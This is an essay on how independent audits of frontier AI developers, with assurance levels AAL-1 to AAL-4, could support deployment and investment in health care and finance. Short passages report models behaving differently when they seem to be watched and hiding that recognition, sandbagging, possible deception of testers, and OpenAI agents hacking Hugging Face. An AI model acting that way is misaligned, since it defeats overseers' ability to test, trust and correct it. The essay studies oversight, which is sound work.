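# How independent frontier AI audits could support investment and deployment in high-stakes sectors

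## What a frontier AI audit is and who would rely on it

In a frontier AI audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines an AI developer's safety and security. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models and systems that are the most capable available or within about a year of them, and a "developer" is a company that trains such a model or substantially extends what it can do. The auditor verifies specific claims the developer has made, for instance that it tested a model's skill at cyberattacks before release, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against some standard. Outside auditors or inspectors have checked company accounts, aircraft and food for generations, but the practice is new for frontier AI. Much of its vocabulary comes from a framework that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published with 47 co-authors in January 2026.

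Supporters hope that outside scrutiny will make developers safer and help hospitals, banks, power companies, insurers and investors decide whether to commit to a technology they cannot inspect. Audits will help with those decisions only if the confidence they produce is justified. For example, a hospital that buys a model because it is certified has good reason for confidence only if the auditor would have refused to certify a model that did not deserve it.

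Health care, finance and critical infrastructure (such as power, water and transport) are high-stakes sectors because a mistake there can kill people, wipe out savings or cut off essential services, often before anyone can reverse it. Many institutions in these sectors may also rely on the same few models, so one fault could affect all of them at once.

### One claim, five ways of checking it

A developer's claim that its customers are using the model it tested needs checking, because developers usually keep many versions of a model, including snapshots from different points in training, previews for partners and variants adapted for single customers. The same version can also behave differently once someone changes the standing instructions it receives, the filters around it or the tools it can use. Brundage and his co-authors call this "configuration drift", and it can make a sound test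 result out of date within days.

In a self-assessment, the developer checks its own claim. It has every record it needs, so it is well placed to judge whether the claim is true, but a reader outside the company has to take the developer's word for the result. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, says that consumers, businesses and governments ordinarily have to trust what the laboratories report about their own tests.

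A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. An outsider could run one on the public product and compare the score with the published figure. A large gap would cast doubt on the published figure, but a match would prove little because different models can get similar scores. The score is even weaker evidence if the developer has already seen the questions, which is called benchmark contamination.

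In red-teaming, skilled people attack a system to look for failures. It is good at showing that a weakness exists. But if the developer gave the attackers a pre-release version, their report describes that version, which may not be the one customers got.

A product certification attests that an item meets a published standard. In the interview with Kahn, Brundage gives the example of a vacuum cleaner whose batteries an independent laboratory has tested for fire risk. This works because next month's batteries will be made on the same production line to the same design. A certificate for an AI model could show that one version met the standard on one date. To support the claim about customers, certifiers would also need an agreed standard and a way to detect changes to the model.

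An audit can include benchmarks and red-teaming, but unlike those tests alone, it also gives the auditor access to the developer's records, staff and internal systems. That access lets the auditor compare the tested model with the one in service, although the least demanding kind of audit accepts the developer's word that they match.

Even if auditors test the right model, they may see behaviour that customers do not. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, whose researchers gave frontier models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they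 had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models do not detect that they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this kind of random sampling does not let anyone anticipate problems.

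In Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, Brundage says he wants auditors to shift their focus from the model to the whole company, because so much depends on what surrounds a model. The framework covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or sabotage of the developer's models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It does not cover organisations that only use a model somebody else built. A hospital's own installation therefore needs a separate deployment assessment, which checks one system in one setting, with its own users, data and safeguards.

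### Who is proposing it

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there, then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that opened publicly in January 2026 alongside the framework. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its purpose is to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI runs pilots but does not intend to become a large auditor. It also campaigns, and it endorsed the bill that became Illinois's audit law.

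By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would fund 14 staff for two years. Its donors are Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the investor Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the AI Underwriting Company, and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of its funding. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

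The AI Underwriting Company has the clearest commercial interest. It is a specialist AI insurer that writes standards for the businesses it covers, and Brundage told Kahn that it gave money because it saw the value of auditing in checking compliance with those standards. More audits would give it more to sell. The framework also cites the company's proposed underwriting standard as an example of how insurers might reward audited models, so it uses a donor's product as evidence for that donor's market. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong. An insurer that pays claims also loses money when an auditor passes a developer that should have failed, so it has some reason to want accurate audits as well as more of them. A firm that sells audits has a weaker financial reason to want accuracy. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) raises the question of who audits the AI auditors, and Desai heads an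 assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

### The four assurance levels

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, given by someone other than the party making it. Brundage and his co-authors divide it into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, not how good the developer's safeguards are. For example, an auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

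| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness as the authors judged it in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
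| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An **AAL-1** audit covers one system. The auditor queries several versions of it from outside, reads the model's written reasoning and its raw probabilities for each next word, and can switch some of the safety filters on and off. The developer provides an organisation chart, written statements about training and interviews with key staff. The auditor uses this access and information to run private tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and limited red-teaming. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An audit like this can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, as well as glaring gaps between a company's policies and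 its documents. It will miss abilities that take ingenuity to draw out, practices that depart from the paperwork, and anything the company chooses to hide. The auditor also relies on the developer's statement that customers have the same model that was tested. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call this an audit at all.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor examines direct evidence as well as the company's statements. It gets a partial view inside the main systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and the company's unredacted safety cases. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) It also interviews staff from the safety, security, policy and product teams. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately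 underperforms, and compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. This is the first level at which the auditor independently checks the example claim. It might conclude that it had reproduced the internal evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for this launch. An audit at this level should reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying, so it could miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

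At **AAL-3**, auditors have access to the whole company. They can study the models' internal workings, interview anyone relevant and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They also keep accounts of computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. Monitoring continues for years, and a certificate stops being valid when a material change breaks one of its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. Funding must come from a source other than the developer. An auditor at this level could state that it had seen every major training run and that the computing accounts ruled out others above an agreed size. The audit should detect most concealment, but it could still miss collusion among several parties or a developer that had corrupted the monitoring equipment. The paper concedes that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 where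 the stakes are highest.

**AAL-4** assumes that a rich and determined developer is trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, the hardware produces proof of what it has run, and informants can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power or theft. This level is intended for agreements between rival states, and the result is described as "treaty-grade". These measures should detect even small hidden training runs. The remaining risks are an evasion technique that no designer foresaw or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

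The authors recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They are very uncertain about the costs. Still, an audit costing $1 million would take 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue at a company taking in $500 million, the threshold at which Illinois's law begins to apply, so price alone is unlikely to stop a large developer from commissioning an AAL-2 audit. Finding and keeping qualified people is harder than finding the money, because the companies under audit can hire them away.

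### What has changed since January 2026

The early to mid-2026 date for AAL-2 depended on better ways to protect each side's secrets and on standard methods. There has been real progress on protecting secrets.

An outside tester normally sends its questions through the developer's own service, where the developer can read them and could later train on them. Developers could hand over the model itself instead, but they almost never do. In August 2026 AVERI and several partners tried a way to keep both the questions and the model private, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the pilot as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model of its class. In the procedure MINT Research describes, both sides first approved the code that would run. Google's encrypted model and AVERI's encrypted questions, which were unused items from a safety test suite called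 AILuminate, then went into a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The team estimated that encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

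The team's technical report lists the pilot's limits. Some of Google's proprietary code remained closed to inspection. Google's services signed and verified the hardware's proof of what had run, so AVERI still had to trust Google for that step. The whole test ran on a single chip. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the cheapest model in its family and more than a year past its general release, which probably puts it outside the framework's definition of frontier AI. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and no safety score was made public, so a hospital considering Gemini could learn that such a test is possible but not how the model performed.

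Another exercise, also in August, went deeper into a developer's records. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the independent evaluator METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises working through roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, arguably the most important question for anyone deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's next model. Neither this review nor the Gemini pilot fits the description of AAL-2, which calls for months of work across a company's systems and practices.

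Standard methods have developed more slowly. The AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member, has issued a first standard, AEF-1, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard", with a more detailed gold standard still to be written. In September 2026, Krywko found that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves. The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims still rested entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors they had picked.

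Demand for audits is growing faster than the methods for doing them. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and has offered them access at Anthropic comparable to that of its own risk teams. On paper, that comes close to AAL-3. But an audit requires more than access, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

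### Who would read an audit, and what they have to decide

Under the framework, outsiders would receive a summary or a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would state the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out, the assurance level, and the conclusions with the reasoning behind them.

**Deployers** are the organisations that use a model, such as hospitals, banks and grid operators. They must decide whether to use it for a particular task, with what safeguards, and when to switch it off. The scope section matters most to them, because a favourable conclusion about one version of a model may not cover the version they are buying. Government agencies face the same decisions when they buy models, and AVERI would like public purchasing rules in fields such as health and defence to require audits.

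**Insurers** must decide whether to offer cover, at what price and with which exclusions. Some would insure the developers, and others would insure businesses that depend on them. Kahn gives the example of a large company that runs key processes on an AI model, whose insurer could make an audit a condition of its business-continuity policy. An insurer needs to know how often failures happen and how much they cost. A statement that a developer followed its own release procedure is only indirect evidence of either.

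**Investors** must decide what to pay for a share of a developer, or of a company that builds on its models. Brundage argued to Kahn that firms investing millions or billions of dollars should want to know whether they are taking on hidden risks. Once a developer is publicly listed, shareholders could also sue it if it had skipped audits and a safety failure brought down its share price. However, investors may knowingly accept considerable risk if the possible gain is large enough.

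**Lenders** can expect at most repayment with interest, so a bank that finances a developer or its data centres is concerned with whether some failure could stop the borrower's income before the loan falls due. A loan may run for many years, while the conclusions of an AAL-1 audit can become outdated within weeks. A lender would therefore benefit more from requiring the borrower to keep an audit current than from a single report at signing.

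**Regulators** decide whether a company has met its obligations and whether to investigate or take action. An authority that oversees AI developers would read an audit for evidence of compliance. A bank supervisor or medical regulator would ask the narrower question of whether an institution it oversees was right to rely on the developer. Regulators may also be able to demand the full report when other readers get only the summary, so they could see how much the summary left out.

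## The argument that audits would lead to more deployment and investment

Frontier AI is unusually hard to invest in or deploy responsibly, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Buyers do not know how the systems will behave, may be liable if something goes wrong, and have much less information than the developer. The authors expect credible audits to bring wider adoption by giving deployers and investors "better-founded confidence in safety and security claims". Set out step by step, their argument has five premises:

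1. Doubt about safety and security holds back some uses of frontier AI that would be worthwhile.
2. The developer has most of the information that would settle the doubt.
3. An auditor with enough access can find that information out.
4. Outsiders will believe the auditor's conclusion and act on it.
5. Their decisions will then be better, and not only bolder.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough to predict more deployment. But a worthless certificate that everybody believed would also increase deployment, so premise 5 must also be true for audits to do any good.

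Premise 1 concerns what stops people from deploying AI or investing in it. If a hospital is holding back because the software is too expensive or does not work with its patient records, an audit of the developer will not change its decision. Surveys of adopters can show how common such reasons are.

Brundage and colleagues support premise 2 with four reasons why non-public information will matter more over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and nobody can learn about those systems by testing the public product. Developers also withhold some details, such as their analysis of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, because publishing them would help attackers. As systems come to combine several interacting models, their final answers will reveal less about how they work. More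 capable models may also deceive testers or deliberately underperform. However, Brundage and colleagues also say that developers do not fully understand their own systems. Where nobody has the answer, an auditor has to do new research, which is harder than checking records.

Some evidence supports premise 3. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders with good access can find faults, but not how many they miss. Whether premise 4 holds depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor.

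### Four ways an audit could change decisions

Brundage and colleagues describe four routes from an audit to more deployment or investment. The simplest is shared due diligence. Ideally, a company would investigate a developer before relying on its model, but few companies have the staff to do this, and no developer is likely to open its records to thousands of customers. One audit could replace all those investigations, which would most benefit the organisations with the least AI expertise. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million and 500 organisations relied on it, the cost would be $2,000 per organisation.

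Organisations that rely on the same audit are also exposed to the same mistakes. If 500 organisations made their own enquiries, at least a few would probably notice that a developer was weak. But if they all rely on one auditor who missed the problem, all of them may deploy the faulty model.

Audits could also increase deployment by clarifying the standard of care. What counts as careful use of frontier AI is unsettled, so an adopter cannot rule out that a court will later find its decision negligent. An audit would let the adopter show, before any harm occurs, that it followed a recognised practice. This could increase deployment even if the audits were poor. A bank that mainly wants protection from blame needs an audit that courts and regulators accept, even if it is bad at detecting weak developers. Such an audit could give the bank good reason to feel legally secure without giving it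 any more reason to trust the model.

Audits could also help careful developers win contracts, especially from governments and regulated industries, by letting them prove that they are careful. This would give other developers a reason to improve. Similar schemes for simpler products have had mixed results. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reviews studies in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the better-graded ones. Public report cards in health care also influenced providers and patients, but they encouraged some providers to favour lower-risk patients, which improves a score without improving care. AI developers could similarly focus on whatever auditors measure.

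Finally, audits could improve access to insurance and capital. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because it is new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give insurers the data they need to cover developers, and to let them offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Developers with insurance might then raise money more cheaply. This process has more steps than the others, and insurers would first have to work out how to set prices using auditors' findings.

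### Why careful developers might lose out without audits

The idea that audits would reward careful developers draws on the theory of adverse selection, which describes how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the theory using used cars. An owner knows whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they do not sell. The average quality of the cars on offer then falls, buyers will pay even less, and more owners withdraw.

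In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. If the market price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

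Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. Careful developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. Customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful developers more. A used car's quality is more or less fixed, so its owner can only sell it or keep it, but a careful developer might stay in the market and spend less on safety.

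A developer's reputation also depends partly on other developers. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of how one company's failure can set back a whole industry, including its safer members. A developer could therefore pass every audit and still lose customers because of an accident at an unaudited rival. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want nearly all developers to take part in audits.

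Audits could become common without a legal requirement. If audits are cheap and customers treat the lack of one as a bad sign, the best developer has a reason to get audited, then the next best, until only the worst remain unaudited. Economists call this unravelling. But Erlei and colleagues point out that it is often incomplete, because sellers reveal information selectively and delay or hide bad news. If customers do not mind the lack of an audit, developers that pay for one have higher costs than their competitors.

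The market for frontier AI differs from Akerlof's used-car market in several ways that should make adverse selection weaker. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so customers can get to know all of them. Customers also deal with the same developer repeatedly. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies because a disappointed customer can retaliate by buying less in future. If a model keeps making mistakes in a bank's letters, the bank can switch to a competitor. Independent organisations also test the leading models and publish the results. Many people and companies are buying frontier AI, so the market has not collapsed as it does in Akerlof's example.

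However, repeated dealings mostly reveal common failures. A security weakness that would let someone steal the model, or a fault that appears once in ten million uses, could go unnoticed for years and then cause a huge loss. A hospital that has used a model every day for a year may know little more about these dangers than a new customer.

Audits resemble licensing, another of Akerlof's remedies, because someone other than the seller vouches for quality. Akerlof warned that the institutions that fix these markets can gain harmful power. If hospitals refused to use unaudited models, the few firms able to do the audits would have a lot of influence over which developers could sell to hospitals.

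### What outsiders can already measure

The existence of public testing is also an objection to premise 2, because it shows that outsiders can find out some important things without the developer's help. For example, a model that guesses when it does not know the answer could be dangerous in a hospital or a bank. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, tests for this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, using factual questions on subjects such as health, law and business. The firm calculates what share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly got a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none.

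Leading models differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

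The rate is calculated only from the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it answered about 65 per cent of all the questions correctly and about 17 per cent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent correctly and about 5 per cent wrongly. A hospital might reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon because it gave fewer wrong answers, even though it also gave fewer correct ones, and the hospital would not need an audit to make this comparison.

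The results also seem fairly hard to game. Benchmark contamination is still possible, but Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60 per cent of its main index on tests with private questions or answers. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience differed by an average of only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. A model's settings may matter more. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent at high reasoning effort but 4 per cent at medium, so a deployer needs the figure for the setting it plans to use.

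A model's answers do not reveal many of the things a deployer might worry about. These include whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model or tamper with it, how the developer uses powerful systems that it has not released, and how many serious incidents it has recorded and what it did about them. Only someone with access to the company can check these things. Even published information about testing has gaps. Brundage and colleagues note that it rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

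So premise 2 is true of only some kinds of information. If a company wants a model to draft routine letters, its main risk is probably wrong answers, and it may learn enough from public scores and its own trial. An audit would add more for a grid operator, which has to worry about rare failures and about attackers who gain access to the model through the developer.

### How accurate an audit has to be

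A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the quality of the audit. Suppose that 70 per cent of developers are sound and 30 per cent are weak, and that a deployer cannot tell them apart. The deployer gains 10 if it deploys a sound developer's model and loses 40 if it deploys a weak one's. If it always deployed, over 1,000 decisions it would gain 7,000 from the 700 sound developers and lose 12,000 on the 300 weak ones, an average loss of 5 per decision. It therefore declines, and misses out on all 700 sound developers, which is the kind of waste that premise 1 describes.

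Suppose an audit passes 95 per cent of sound developers and 20 per cent of weak ones. Of the 1,000 developers, 665 sound ones and 60 weak ones pass, so a developer that passed has about a 92 per cent chance of being sound (665 out of 725). Deploying after a pass gains the deployer about 5.9 on average, so it deploys all 725 times and gains 4,250 in total. With a perfect audit it would have gained 7,000. Of the 2,750 difference, 2,400 is losses from false passes, where weak developers passed the audit, and 350 is missed gains from the 35 sound developers that failed.

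A lax audit could leave the deployer worse off than no audit. If 80 per cent of weak developers pass, the number of passes rises from 725 to 905, and 240 of those go to weak developers. Only 73 per cent of the developers that pass are then sound, and deploying loses about 3.3 on average. A deployer that knew how lax the audit was would ignore it and decline to deploy, as it would have done without an audit, but one that trusted the audit would deploy 905 times and lose 2,950 in total.

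The break-even point lies between these two audits. Let *s* be the share of developers that are sound, *t* the share of sound developers that pass, *f* the share of weak developers that pass, *G* the gain and *L* the loss. Deploying after a pass is worthwhile on average if

*s* × *t* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *f* × *L*.

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 6.65 and the right side is 0.3 × *f* × 40 = 12*f*, so the audit is useful only if weak developers pass less than about 55 per cent of the time.

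That limit becomes much stricter as the possible loss grows. If the deployer could lose 200 instead of 40, weak developers must pass less than about 11 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of deploying after a pass for both losses.

| Share of weak developers that pass | Chance that a passed developer is sound | Average value if the loss is 40 | Average value if the loss is 200 |
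|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 70% | −5.0 | −53.0 |
| 80% | 73% | −3.3 | −45.7 |
| 20% | 92% | +5.9 | −7.4 |
| 5% | 98% | +8.9 | +5.4 |

The audit that passes 20 per cent of weak developers is good enough for a deployer that could lose 40, but a deployer that could lose 200 would be wrong to rely on it. A certificate may therefore justify using a model for office work but not in intensive care. Brundage and colleagues propose several assurance levels partly because, they argue, no single kind of audit can serve every purpose.

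Real developers do not fall neatly into two groups, and real audits report on particular claims instead of giving one overall pass. A larger problem with applying the example is that frontier AI audits are too new and too few for anyone to know how often they pass weak developers, so a deployer that reads a favourable report today cannot tell which row of the table applies.

### When an audit should reduce deployment

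The arithmetic assumes that deployers use the information sensibly. Erlei and colleagues tested whether people do so in an experiment with 330 people recruited online. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90 per cent of the time and bad ones about 15 per cent. Some participants knew nothing about the individual systems. Others saw an accuracy label that resembled an imperfect audit, because all the good systems and a third of the bad ones had a high score.

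The labels had no significant effect on how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. When three of the ten systems were bad, participants who saw the labels got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than those who did not. When six were bad, they got about 0.8 more right. When nine were bad, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In that case, only one of the four systems with a high score was good, so even someone who read the labels correctly had a 75 per cent chance of picking a bad one.

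Another group could see exactly which system was good, yet they handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions and earned about 20 per cent less than they would have by always using that system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. If hospital managers feel the same way, even an excellent audit might not persuade them to deploy AI. However, the participants were individuals playing for small bonuses, and an organisation with a purchasing committee may behave differently. The results give more support to the claim that better information improves decisions than to the claim that it increases use, since imperfect labels did not increase use.

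Participants without labels also made the opposite mistake, using AI more than they should have when most of the systems were bad. Some organisations may be making this mistake with frontier AI now, and a good audit would give them a reason to stop.

Suppose, for example, that 90 per cent of developers are sound, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40 as before. Deploying without an audit now gains 5 on average, so the deployer goes ahead all 1,000 times and gains 5,000. If it uses the audit that passes 95 per cent of sound developers and 20 per cent of weak ones, it deploys only 875 times but gains 7,750. Of the 125 developers it turns down, 45 are sound. It is right to turn them all down, because it can't tell which are sound and would lose an average of 22 each time it deployed after a failed audit.

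## Whether missing assurance is what holds deployment back

The argument for audits starts from the premise that doubt about safety and security holds back worthwhile uses of frontier AI. A lack of audits clearly has not stopped adoption in general, since hospitals and banks have adopted AI quickly over the past three years, when independent audits of frontier developers barely existed. It could still be holding back uses that can do serious harm, such as diagnosis, which have spread less widely than the use of AI for paperwork.

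### How much AI organisations use without audits

The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The detailed results, in the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), support a lower figure. In January and February, the association asked 1,692 physicians which of 17 uses of AI they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72 per cent chose at least one. The other 9 per cent included in the 81 per cent were unsure which uses their practice offered.

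Most of this use involves reading and paperwork. Thirty-nine per cent of the physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30 per cent to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28 per cent to document visits, charts or billing codes. Only 17 per cent used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024. These categories don't perfectly separate safe uses from dangerous ones, because a wrong summary of the standard of care could also lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

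Hospitals show a similar pattern, although some of their headline figures are also imprecise. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of US health systems use AI, based on a survey of 120. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) describes the same 75 per cent as systems that have AI or plan to get it. Note-taking was the most common use, at 68 per cent.

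Some hospitals use AI for much more than note-taking. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 43 US non-profit health systems. Ninety per cent had deployed AI for medical imaging in at least some areas, and 67 per cent had deployed it to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even though several studies had questioned the accuracy of sepsis prediction. However, these tools are mostly built for one task, and many imaging products go through regulatory review, so their spread does not show that hospitals would trust an unaudited frontier model with the same decisions.

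Financial firms depend more visibly on frontier developers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations, of which 352 are financial firms and the rest are AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 81 per cent were adopting AI at some level and 76 per cent used OpenAI's models. Four of their five most common uses were back-office functions, led by process automation at 79 per cent. But 57 per cent were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54 per cent for modelling credit risk. Mistakes in fraud detection can block a customer's payments, and mistakes in credit risk models can lead a bank to make bad loans.

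A lack of audits can't be much of an obstacle to using AI for drafting and summarising. Its effect on higher-stakes uses is harder to judge, because slow adoption could have other causes. For example, hospitals may be waiting for diagnostic tools that work better. Only 19 per cent of the health systems working on AI diagnosis told Poon and colleagues that they had achieved a high degree of success, compared with 53 per cent for clinical documentation.

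### The reasons hospitals and banks give

Poon and colleagues asked health systems to rank six possible barriers to AI, while the Cambridge researchers let financial firms choose any number of "pain points". The table shows the share of health systems that ranked each barrier first or second, and the share of firms that chose each of the six most common pain points. A dash means there is no published figure for that group.

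| Reason | US health systems, autumn 2024 | Financial firms, published April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immature AI tools | 77% | – |
| Money (for firms, also other resources) | 47% | 29% |
| Regulation or law | 40% | 23% |
| Low use by clinicians | 17% | – |
| Lack of expertise or technology | 14% | Talent 41%, technology 28% |
| Lack of support from leaders | 7% | – |
| Data availability or quality | – | 40% |
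| Measuring impact and returns | – | 24% |

An audit of a developer would not address most of these problems. The hospitals' main complaint, immature tools, is harder to interpret. Some respondents may have meant that the tools perform poorly, for example by often missing cancers, which an audit could reveal but not fix. Others may have called tools immature because they could not tell whether the tools were safe, and an audit might help them. None of the six options mentioned safety or a lack of independent evidence, so the results don't show which meaning respondents had in mind.

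Surveys that ask about safety do find concern. In McKinsey research, 43 per cent of health care leaders described risk and safety as a roadblock to generative AI, although integration with existing systems ranked first. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) reports that health system leaders surveyed in November 2025 considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care and preferred AI that supports clinicians. This suggests that some hospitals deploy AI they distrust by keeping a person in charge.

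Integration seems to matter a great deal. *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports a survey of more than 60 senior technology leaders at US health systems by Qventus, a software vendor, in which 74 per cent named reliance on their electronic records supplier as an obstacle. Qventus may benefit if hospitals stop waiting for those suppliers, but a much larger survey also suggests that integration matters. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that, among 2,174 US hospitals surveyed in 2024, generative AI was more common in teaching hospitals, members of larger health systems, and users of Epic's records software. All of these hospitals faced the same lack of developer audits, so something else must explain the differences between them. Larger organisations may be able to afford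 their own checks, in which case a shared audit might help smaller hospitals catch up.

The strongest apparent support for premise 1 comes from the American Medical Association's survey, in which 88 per cent of physicians said it was important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. But physicians could rate any number of factors as important, and a majority did so for 19 of the 21 listed. When the association asked them to choose the two things that would help most in evaluating or implementing AI, 33 per cent chose clinical evidence for the tool and only 11 per cent chose a marketplace of vetted products. Clinical evidence shows how a tool performs with patients, which an audit of the company behind the model would not normally establish.

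Concern about AI's risks also does not necessarily stop firms from deploying it. In the Cambridge survey, 70 per cent of financial firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a risk, yet most were deploying AI. Problems with responsible-AI tools were among the six most common pain points for regulators, 18 per cent of whom reported them, but not among the six most common for firms.

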